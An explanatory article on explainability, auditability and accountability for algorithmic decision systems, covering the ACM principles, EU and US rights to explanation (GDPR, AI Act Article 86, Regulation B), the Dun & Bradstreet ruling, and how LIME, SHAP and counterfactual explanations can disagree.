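# Explainability, auditability and accountability for algorithmic systems: what each principle demands in practice

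## Where the three principles come from and what they say

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use algorithmic systems to make or recommend decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose application a recruiter reads, and how many hours of home care a disabled person receives. An algorithmic system is the software that produces the decision, together with its data, its settings and the people and procedures around it. The software may be a large machine-learning model or a scoring sheet that adds up a dozen points. Three principles recur in proposals for governing these systems. The organisation should explain its decisions (explainability), keep the system in a state that outsiders can examine (auditability), and answer for the results (accountability).

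The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest educational and scientific computing society, has published two lists of principles that include all three. Its US Public Policy Council (USACM) issued seven principles in January 2017 as the *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), and a joint release with ACM's European council followed in May (ACM SIGAI, 2017). The main worry was bias. ACM asked in its press release, *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), whether job sites send more listings for well-paid work to men than to women, and whether the computer-generated reports that influence sentencing and parole are biased against African Americans.

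Simson Garfinkel, who co-chaired the working group on the subject, wrote in American Scientist that the list was modeled on the fair information practices that privacy regulators had developed over forty years. The principles therefore prescribe no particular ethics. According to Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, they are meant to let people inspect a system and compare it with whatever ethical standard applies.

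In October 2022 ACM's US and European technology policy committees published a new list of nine principles, *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022). Its recommendations also cover systems that contain no AI. Neither list is binding. ACM treats a text as official policy only if its Council or Executive Committee adopts it, and attributes statements like these to the committees that produce them. In June 2023 the committees applied the nine principles to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They adapted four, including auditability, and reaffirmed the other five unchanged, according to ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023). The 2022 wording on explainability and accountability therefore still stands.

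Both lists address their demands to a varying set of owners, builders, institutions, managers and operators. Four roles cover most of them. The developer builds the system or the model inside it. The EU's AI Act, which divides duties between developers and deployers, uses the word "provider" for the developer. The deployer uses the system in its own decisions. The user operates the system or relies on its output. The affected person is the subject of the decision, and usually neither chose the system nor operates it. When a county buys scoring software to set home-care hours, the software company is the developer, the county is the deployer, the caseworker who reads the score is the user, and the disabled resident is the affected person. A bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and deployer.

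Writers often blur the last two roles. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) writes of protecting "users", although the people at risk include loan applicants who never use the system. The difference matters in practice because better training for the caseworker may leave the resident no better informed.

### The wording in 2017 and 2022

| Principle | USACM, 2017 | Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022 |
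|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "encouraged to produce explanations" of procedures and of specific decisions | "encouraged to produce information" on procedures (interpretability) and on specific decisions (explainability) |
| Auditability | "recorded so that they can be audited in cases where harm is suspected" | "audited and results replicated in cases where harm is suspected or alleged" |
| Accountability | "held responsible for decisions made by the algorithms that they use" | "responsible for entire systems as deployed in their specific contexts" |

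USACM had already asked for an account of the procedure an algorithm follows in general and of why it produced a specific decision. The 2022 committees called the first interpretability and the second explainability. A county can provide interpretability by publishing that its formula weighs mobility, age and living arrangements, without telling a resident why the weekly allowance fell from 30 hours to 18. The committees also moved the task from "systems and institutions" to managers, who are people and can carry it out.

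Alongside the new names, Baeza-Yates and Matthews distinguish explanations from "after-the-fact rationalizations that do not reflect the evidence" or the process behind a conclusion. A caseworker might write, plausibly but falsely, that the hours fell because the resident's mobility had improved, when the formula had responded to a mistyped age. A faithful explanation would report the age, because it determined the output. Satisfying the principle therefore requires someone to check the explanation against what the system did. The committees add that a wrong explanation may be worse than none, and they point to medicine, where one symptom can correspond to many illnesses. They also state, without citing evidence, that in many cases explainability does not reduce accuracy.

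An audit is an independent assessment of a system against stated expectations, done so that others can hold someone to account. A system is auditable when there are enough records, and enough access to them, to make an audit possible. In 2017 this mainly meant logging, which the two ACM councils, in a commentary in Communications of the ACM, connected with dispute resolution and regulatory compliance. Replication, added in 2022, is much harder. To reproduce a result from last March, the county needs the version of the model that ran in March, its settings, and the resident's data as they stood that day, including any errors. The added word "alleged" also makes a complaint reason enough to open the records, whereas under the earlier wording the organisation itself might be the only party in a position to suspect harm.

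The committees also want organisations to publish their auditing strategies, so that individuals, public interest groups and researchers can review them and recommend improvements. They join auditability to contestability, the opportunity to question an outcome and seek redress for its effects. This connects the records to the people whom a decision has harmed, but only loosely, because managers "should ensure" that the records exist, whereas regulators "should encourage" mechanisms for contesting a decision.

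On accountability, the two councils wrote in 2017 to counter what they called, in Communications of the ACM, the "common deflection of blame to an automated system". Under the 2022 text, a deployer also answers for the whole system as it runs in its own setting. The county cannot defend a bad decision by showing that the model did well in the developer's tests if county staff fed it stale data or treated its score as a verdict. Once a problem comes to light, the deployer should also document how it will remedy the problem and under what circumstances it should suspend or end the use of the system. The committees do not ask for this document any earlier, which is a weakness, because an organisation that begins to define its stopping conditions after a failure will do so under pressure and with an interest in carrying on.

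Both lists use a weaker verb for explanation than for accountability. Organisations are "encouraged" to explain, but they "should" be accountable "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithm reached its result. A deployer whose model nobody can explain therefore hasn't broken a strict requirement, but it can't use the model's obscurity as a defence.

Baeza-Yates and Matthews make firmer demands of governments than of managers. They say policy makers should mandate audit trails. They also want policy makers to require, or at least encourage, levels of explainability and auditability for different classes of system, because market forces are unlikely to make companies weigh risks that fall on other people. Transparency requirements should rise with a system's impact, and so be stricter for hiring, housing, credit and public benefits than for trivial uses. The committees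 leave open who is liable for a mistake, saying that liability, the legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, "must be determined by law and public policy". Any enforceable right to an explanation must also come from legislation.

### What became of the other four principles

The rest of the 2017 list remains under new headings. Awareness of bias is now part of the principle of minimising harm. Access and redress became the contestability half of the auditability principle, with nearly the same wording. Validation and testing is now split among routine impact assessments for discriminatory harm, independent verification for systems with a critical effect on life and well-being, and a file of test results, errors and fixes kept throughout a system's life.

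Data provenance, the record of where training data came from, became part of the principle of transparency, and the requirement became weaker. USACM had written that builders "should" maintain a description of how the data was collected. In the 2022 version, developers are "encouraged" to document how they selected their datasets, which they can do without knowing how the data was collected.

The provisions on secrecy changed in the opposite direction. The 2017 text allowed privacy, trade secrets and the risk of manipulation to justify limiting access to qualified and authorised people. The 2022 text keeps that allowance but adds that such concerns do not justify limiting third-party scrutiny or failing to acknowledge and repair a developer's errors. Most of the wholly new material falls outside the three principles. It includes requirements that designers have the competence, authorisation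 and scientific basis to build a system, and that they report its environmental impact.

### Five sources of opacity

In 2017, USACM gave technical, economic and social reasons why outsiders may be unable to see how a decision was made, and listed trade secrets under the economic reasons. The 2022 committees made competition a separate category and added an informational category.

Opacity is informational when an organisation uses people's data without their knowledge or explicit consent. Matthews notes that purchasing patterns can stand in for medical conditions. A shopper who does not know that a model uses old receipts has no reason to question its output. Technical opacity comes from the algorithm itself, which may be hard to interpret. Matthews recounts an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained an image classifier on wolves surrounded by snow and dogs without it, and the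 classifier relied on the snow. Reviewers who did not see which part of each image had most influenced the classification were much more likely to trust the results than those who did.

Economic opacity comes from the cost of being open. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), developers often work on several projects at once, and the industry tends to regard documenting data as time-consuming and optional. Competitive opacity protects trade secrets or keeps people from gaming the system. In Idaho, requests to explain a drop in Medicaid benefits (public health coverage for people on low incomes) were first met with a claim of trade secrecy. According to Matthews, forced disclosure later revealed incorrect input data, undisclosed problems with internal testing and fundamental statistical flaws in the formula. Social opacity arises where revealing the inputs would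 breach somebody's privacy. For example, a child-protection agency could not show a parent all the information behind a risk score without exposing what neighbours and teachers had told it.

These causes call for different remedies. A better explanation method helps with the wolf classifier, but it would have done little for the people in Idaho, who needed someone with the power to compel disclosure. It makes sense to treat trade secrecy separately from cost, because more money does not overcome a refusal to disclose.

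### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

The ACM committees wrote that organisations "should be held accountable" but did not specify by whom. Much of the research on algorithmic accountability fills this gap with a definition from public administration. Bovens, writing about the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a journalist. In the home-care case, the county is the actor, and a court or an ombudsman could be the forum.

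Publication alone does not meet this definition. A county that posts its formula online is transparent and may give a forum the information it needs, but no particular body has to read the formula, ask about it or judge it. Likewise, a complete archive falls short if no forum can consult it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) explains that, on Bovens's model, records support accountability where they help someone give an account to a forum.

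Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, even if none are imposed, distinguishes being called to account from providing information without commitment. He prefers the word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries often secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. The penalty can also come from outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Kun is blunter: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Bovens's version seems more useful for algorithmic systems, because the bodies best able to investigate them may lack the power to enforce.

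*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, refines the scheme by making the standards for judging the actor a separate element, alongside the actor, the forum, the process and the implications. The relation holds only when all five are present. Adding standards is sensible because without them a forum has little to judge by except its own preferences.

The actor has to be a person or an organisation, because a scoring formula cannot be punished with a fine. In the chapter's fuller definition, the forum questions a responsible party, although Kun sometimes describes AI as the agent that the forum questions and sanctions.

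Affected people can try to act as a forum themselves. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) treats their challenges as a way of seeking accountability, in which they demand an explanation, a remedy or an institutional change and thereby assert their standing to demand it. The organisation may comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect or refuse. Unless another body can impose consequences for a refusal, a resident who writes to the county depends largely on its goodwill.

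### How the three principles depend on one another

An explanation gives a person reasons, an audit gives an examiner evidence, and accountability imposes consequences for ignoring either. None of them guarantees the others. *FunnelAudit*, a paper on recommender systems by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), calls accountability "a relationship, not a property of an explanation alone". Verma and colleagues define auditability so that an examiner can assess a system against set standards even if it is not explainable, though they add that explanations make the examiner's work easier.

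Suppose three counties had different ways of handling the case of the resident whose home care fell from 30 hours a week to 18. One county sends a letter that correctly identifies which answers on the assessment form lowered the total. But it kept no copy of the formula used at the time, and no office will hear a complaint, so the resident can't use the explanation to challenge the cut.

A neighbouring county gives residents no reasons for its decisions but keeps complete records of them. An outside auditor reruns a year of decisions and finds that the formula miscounts people who live alone. The auditor's report goes to the county's managers, who don't have to act on it.

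The last county has neither reasons nor records, and nobody there can reconstruct the formula. A court still summons the director to justify relying on it, finds the justification inadequate and orders the county to restore the 30 hours. The court can do this because the director has to explain the county's conduct (why it bought the system, what checks it made, why it kept using it), not the arithmetic behind one result. The ACM committees rely on the same distinction when they insist on accountability where explanation is infeasible. But the order helps only the resident who went to court, because without records the county cannot find the other people whose hours the formula wrongly cut.

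## What a person affected by a decision must be told

The ACM committees left enforceable rights to an explanation to legislators, who have created them only piecemeal. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a machine makes alone, and the AI Act adds a right for decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems. The United States has no general federal right of this kind, but since the 1970s lenders there have had to explain credit refusals to applicants.

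Before an organisation writes to somebody it has turned down, it therefore needs to know whether one of these duties applies, who owes the explanation to whom, what the explanation must cover and in how much detail, and what it may leave out.

### Whether a duty to explain applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. For the same class of decisions, Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to know whether automated decision-making took place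 and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

Article 22 applies regardless of the type of software. It covers a spreadsheet that adds up a dozen points as readily as a neural network, provided that nobody exercises judgement between the total and the refusal. If a person exercises real judgement, the decision falls outside the article and the right to information is no longer guaranteed. The EU's highest court limited this exception in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, which treated a credit score as a decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on it.

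Article 22 still applies in its original form, but the European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described the changes as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. They may not become law. An early compromise draft in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the governments announced that they had agreed a negotiating mandate, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported a day later, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks with the European Parliament still lay ahead.

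Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that the GDPR does not cover. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), so a loan applicant keeps this right even if a loan officer makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit, public benefits, law enforcement and migration. Article 86 excludes one Annex III area, critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right.

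A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may achieve little because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. The restriction to high-risk systems is a serious limitation. The overlap is a less convincing objection, because Article 86 still applies when a human takes a real part in the decision, while the GDPR right does not.

Some people are not guaranteed an explanation under either law. Suppose a European municipality allotted home care like the county in the earlier example, where a caseworker reads a score and then decides. If the caseworker exercises real judgement, the GDPR does not guarantee the resident an explanation. Article 86 would help only if the formula counts as an AI system. The Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces beside *Article 86*, requires a system that "infers, from the input it receives,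 how to generate outputs". A points table that officials wrote by hand probably does not do that. The resident would then have to rely on any duty to give reasons that national administrative law imposes on public bodies.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, has formally applied since then. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties of those who build and use them. For Annex III systems, those sections apply from 2 December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the same dates. A deployer could argue that Article 86 has no effect until the rules that make a system high-risk apply. A claimant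 could reply that Annex III already lists the systems in question. The deployer probably has the better argument, so an affected person should not count on Article 86 before December 2027.

Even then, the Act will not cover many existing systems. It applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market or in use before that date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that put a credit model into service in 2026 and never redesigned it could, on this wording, stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. The law firm Cooley points out that the exemption applies by type and model, so it also covers new copies of an old system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

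American credit law has a simpler test. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires a notice whenever a lender takes "adverse action", which mainly means refusing credit on substantially the terms requested, closing an account or worsening its terms. The duty applies whether a model, a loan officer or both made the decision. However, it covers only credit, so it does not extend to rejected job applicants.

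### Who explains, and who has to ask

The GDPR places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. When a phone company refuses a customer because of a score it bought, the customer may have to get the reasons from the company that sold the score. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, she would ask the phone company, as the deployer, although it may know little about how the score was calculated. Regulation B likewise makes the lender responsible for the notice, so a lender that buys scores must get the reasons from the seller. An explanation given only to the system's user, such as a loan officer, satisfies none of these duties.

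The laws also differ on whether people must ask for an explanation. Under Regulation B, the lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either give its reasons then or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. The GDPR requires controllers to mention automated decision-making in the general information they give people about the use of their data, but they have to explain a particular result only if asked, normally within a month. Article 86 also requires an explanation only on request. Someone who does not know that software played a part, or which company ran it, is unlikely to ask. An organisation that wants its explanations to be useful should send them with the refusal.

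### What the explanation must contain

The leading European case on what an explanation must contain arose from a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend the contract with a customer, CK, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that, because of a trade secret, it did not have to give her any more information.

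The information CK had was of little use. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated a very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had infringed the GDPR, or had at least failed to justify not telling her more. The decision became final, but the company supplied nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act, saying the company had already done enough. CK went back to court, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to decide exactly what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over.

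The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of minimum disclosures. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the EU how much of that list the GDPR required. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22).

| The expert's minimum | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| CK's personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The general right of access in Article 15 entitles her to the data themselves. |
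| The mathematical formula for the score | A complex formula alone is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. |
| The value that CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value | The Court did not require these. A statement of how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. |
| A list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation | If the list contains protected information, it goes to an authority or court, which decides how much CK may see. |

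The Court said the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in reaching the specific result. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, so neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the processing does not excuse the company from explaining it. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court added that the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how it used them.

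For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the decision. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might tell a customer that three more years at the same address would have produced a favourable rating. The company needs the values and ranges on the expert's list to write that sentence truthfully, but the customer does not need them.

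The Court of Justice of the EU also said that if Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it prepared for the phone operator, CK could obtain it through her right of access. The company would also have to explain how it had arrived at the unfavourable result in that profile and why that result differed from the favourable one it had sent her.

The Court was right not to adopt the expert's list as the model for an explanation, since few customers could use the formula. But the Vienna court had wanted the list so that CK could verify what she was told, because it had clear indications that the company's account was false. The judgment lets her check her own data but gives her no automatic access to the material she would need to check the explanation. Only an authority or court that obtains the underlying records can reliably detect a false account that is clear and plausible.

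A company that gives a counterfactual chooses which change to mention, even though several different changes might each have reversed the result. If it tells a customer that a higher income would have led to approval, she cannot tell whether it recorded her income correctly unless it also states the figure it used.

The judgment settled a dispute among legal scholars. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a specific decision. Only recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, mentions such an explanation, and they read Article 15 as requiring only general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it enables people to exercise their rights, and that this amounts to a right to explanation. The Court likewise found in Article 15(1)(h) a "genuine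 right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, because people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. In the ACM committees' terms, the right covers interpretability as well as explainability. However, it extends only to decisions that fall under Article 22, so the scholars who doubted a general right to explanation were partly right.

Article 86 of the AI Act requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of the decision and of the AI system's role in the procedure. The second requirement is more useful. An applicant who learns that the loan officer simply confirmed the model's score knows to look for errors in the data. If the officer overrode a favourable score, the applicant needs to contest the officer's reasons. The article does not specify how fully the deployer must explain the model's workings.

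Regulation B is more concrete. Its Section 1002.9 requires the lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

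The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued two circulars applying these rules to complex algorithms. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders could not use such algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the official sample form when it did not reflect the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty still applies because the circulars only interpreted it, and the regulation contains no exception for models that the lender cannot explain. However, lenders now have more room to argue about how specific a reason must be.

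The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, confirms that the amendments left the notice duty in section 1002.9 unchanged. They did remove the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group without proving that the lender intended the harm. A lawsuit seeks to overturn this change. If the change stands, a woman who learns from her notice that the lender's model penalises part-time work can still check whether the lender recorded her hours correctly, but she has a weaker federal basis for challenging the use of that factor.

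### What a company may withhold

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was trade secrecy. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. A credit-scoring formula could well qualify. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that secrecy can limit what an individual learns. It ruled, however, that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see.

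This procedure rules out general exemptions. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because the balancing must be done case by case and a member state cannot fix its outcome in advance. The balancing also cannot end in a refusal to provide any information. A company might therefore withhold its exact weights but still have to tell the applicant which data it used and what would have changed the result. A blanket claim of trade secrecy, like the first response to the Medicaid recipients in Idaho, would not meet this standard.

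The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on someone bringing a complaint or a lawsuit. CK was still litigating more than five years after the 2019 decision in her favour, over a contract worth €10 a month. Even the 2025 judgment did not end her case, because the Court of Justice only interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Few people will persist that long, so unless supervisory authorities deal with complaints quickly, a company that overstates its need for secrecy runs little risk.

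Regulation B has no comparable procedure and has little need for one, because a lender that names income and payment history as its principal reasons reveals very little about its model.

### A bad and a good refusal notice

One test of any notice is whether the person who receives it could use it to find an error and contest it. Ruth Hanley, an invented applicant, asks an American lender for $9,000 to buy a car. She earns $2,410 a month, but the lender's system recorded $2,140. Her credit report also shows two missed payments on a store card that belongs to another woman with the same name. Ruth doesn't know about either mistake. The two notices below omit some standard wording that US law also requires, such as the statement that federal law prohibits discrimination.

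The bad notice reads:

> Thank you for your application. Our advanced scoring model uses more than 400 factors to reach a fair and objective decision. Unfortunately, your application did not reach the score our lending policy requires. Because the model is confidential, we cannot discuss individual results. You are welcome to apply again in six months.

The good notice reads:

> We have refused your application of 2 November 2026 for a car loan of $9,000. Our scoring model made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The first main reason is that your monthly income, which was $2,140 on the payslip you sent us, was too low for this loan. The second is that your credit report, which we obtained from [name, address and telephone number of the credit bureau], shows missed payments on a Northgate store card in May and June 2026. We would have approved the loan if your monthly income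 had been at least $2,350, or if the report had shown no missed payments. If any of this is wrong, you can write to [name and address] by 15 December with your evidence. The loan officer who reads your letter can reverse the decision and will reply within 14 days. The credit bureau did not make the decision, but you can ask it for a free copy of your report within 60 days and dispute any entry.

Ruth cannot find either mistake from the bad notice because it contains no facts about her, and it gives her nowhere to send a challenge. It also breaches Regulation B, because failing to reach a qualifying score does not count as a reason. It would also fail in the EU, because the lender neither identifies the data it used nor submits its confidentiality claim to an authority or court.

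With the good notice, Ruth can compare the $2,140 figure with her payslip and see that two digits were swapped. She can also see from the $2,350 threshold that correcting this error alone would have secured the loan, so it is worth pursuing. She does not recognise the store card, and she knows which bureau to contact about it. She also has the address of a person who can change the outcome.

An American lender could comply with the law while telling Ruth much less. The sample form for Regulation B includes the phrases "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". Ruth has always paid her bills, so if she were told she was delinquent, she would probably contact the credit bureau, which the lender must name under a separate federal law on credit reports. But she would have no reason to question the statement about her income.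 Someone who earns $2,410 a month can easily believe that it is too little for a $9,000 loan, so the typing error would remain in the file. The lender would only have to add the income figure it recorded, which would reveal nothing about its model.

Even the good notice is useful only if the lender has identified the right reasons. Suppose the model had marked Ruth down for her ZIP code, but the software that generates the reasons had listed her income. She would send in the payslip, wait 14 days and receive a second refusal.

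## Producing an explanation and checking that it is true

Ruth's lender could make that mistake because it relied on separate software to work out why its model had refused her. Some models make such software unnecessary because anyone who has the model and the applicant's data can follow the calculation by hand and see what lowered the result.

### A model that people can read

The credit scorecard is the best-known example. The lender starts every applicant at the same number, adds or subtracts points for each characteristic, and compares the total with a pass mark. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) describe the method in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The developer divides each characteristic into categories and measures how common each category is among people who defaulted, relative to people who did not. A regression then determines how much each measurement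 counts towards the score.

Suppose a lender starts applicants at 650 points and approves those who finish with at least 620. One applicant loses 25 points for each of two missed payments and 20 for a short credit history, and gains 15 for income.

650 − 25 − 25 − 20 + 15 = 595

The applicant is 25 points short. The reasons for refusal are the factors that lowered the score, in order of size: two missed payments (50 points) and a short history (20 points). Income raised the score, so it is not a reason. The same sum gives the counterfactual. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored 620 and passed. A longer history would have added only 20 points, for a total of 615. The short history is therefore a true reason for the low score, but changing it alone would not have changed the decision. An applicant who knows this will check the two missed payments first.

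Even here the lender has a choice, because "minus 20" is a deduction from some starting point and the lender could use a different one, such as a typical approved customer.

| Characteristic | Applicant | Typical approved customer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Credit history | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| Income | +15 | +40 | −25 |
| Total, from 650 | 595 | 685 | −90 |

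On this comparison, income becomes the second reason, ahead of the short history, even though income added points. Both rankings are correct. The official interpretation of Regulation B allows more than one comparison. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the methods it describes include comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark, and comparing the applicant with all applicants.

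### Methods for models that people cannot read

Many lenders' models have no list of points. A gradient-boosted model, for instance, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the effect of one characteristic can depend on several others. The lender then needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision.

A very small model shows how these methods work and where they differ. The model refuses an applicant only if debt is high and credit history is short. The applicant in this example has both, so the model outputs 1 (refuse). It outputs 0 (approve) for any other combination. The full explanation is that the two features together caused the refusal, but most methods must express this as a separate number for each feature.

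LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. (The wolf-and-snow experiment that Matthews recounts comes from the same paper.) The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the opaque model on each. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, then fits a linear model to the results by minimising

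$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2$$

Here *z* is an altered copy, *f* is the opaque model, *g* is the linear model that imitates it, and *π* is the weight for closeness. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

Only four records are possible under the debt-and-history rule. If all four count equally, LIME's linear model gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5. If a record that differs in one feature counts a quarter as much as the original, and a record that differs in both counts a sixteenth, each coefficient rises to 0.8. Both results depend on the analyst's definition of "close" as well as on the lender's rule.

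Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the economist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The method starts from a reference applicant and switches the features, one at a time, to the real applicant's values. It records how much the output changes at each step. Because the order matters, it averages over every possible order:

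$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

In this formula, *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is the group switched before feature *j*. The term *v(S)* is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

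A reference applicant has low debt and a long history. If debt changes first, the output stays at 0, and the later change to history moves it to 1. In the reverse order, the change to debt moves it to 1. Each feature contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

If the reference applicant already has high debt, switching debt changes nothing in either order, while switching history always moves the output from 0 to 1. History therefore gets a value of 1 and debt gets 0, even though the lender's rule and the refused applicant are the same as before.

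A simpler method removes one feature at a time and records the change. The applicant passes without high debt and also passes without the short history, so each feature scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output moved only from 0 to 1. The method can also score features too low, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's example of two fields that record the same missed payment. If either field is removed, the other still supplies the information, so both appear worthless even though the missed payment matters.

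Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to a record that would produce the outcome the analyst specifies, rather than assigning scores. If the purpose is to advise the applicant, the search should exclude changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger. For the debt-and-history rule, either lower debt or a longer credit history would be enough. Which one the software returns depends on the distance measure the analyst chooses, which determines whether $3,000 less debt counts as a smaller change than two more years of credit history.

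| Method | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all records equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, close records favoured | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley, reference has neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley, reference already has high debt | 0 | 1 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual search | names either | names either |

None of these results contains a calculation error, but a lender that sends only the leading reason could write "short credit history" or "high debt" depending on settings that the applicant never sees. Someone whose debt figure is wrong might receive a notice that does not mention debt. The lender could reduce this problem by naming the comparison in the notice ("compared with approved customers who have similar debts") and saying when two features act together.

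### How much the hidden choices matter

Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation of credit-bureau records. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the credit available on cards and other revolving accounts. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the low score. They then compared the applicant with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar. That group used 27 percent of its revolving credit on average, and revolving credit use became the largest contributor.

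How a developer prepares the data can also change the explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced exact ages with age bands, kept the classifier fixed, and compared the explanations before and after. Patel also reran each method on unchanged data to measure how much its explanations varied by chance. In all six conditions, the SHAP value for age changed by more than this chance variation. Depending on the condition, 45 to 94 percent of cases showed a large change in the SHAP explanation while the predicted class stayed the same. The prediction changed in at most 5.8 percent of cases.

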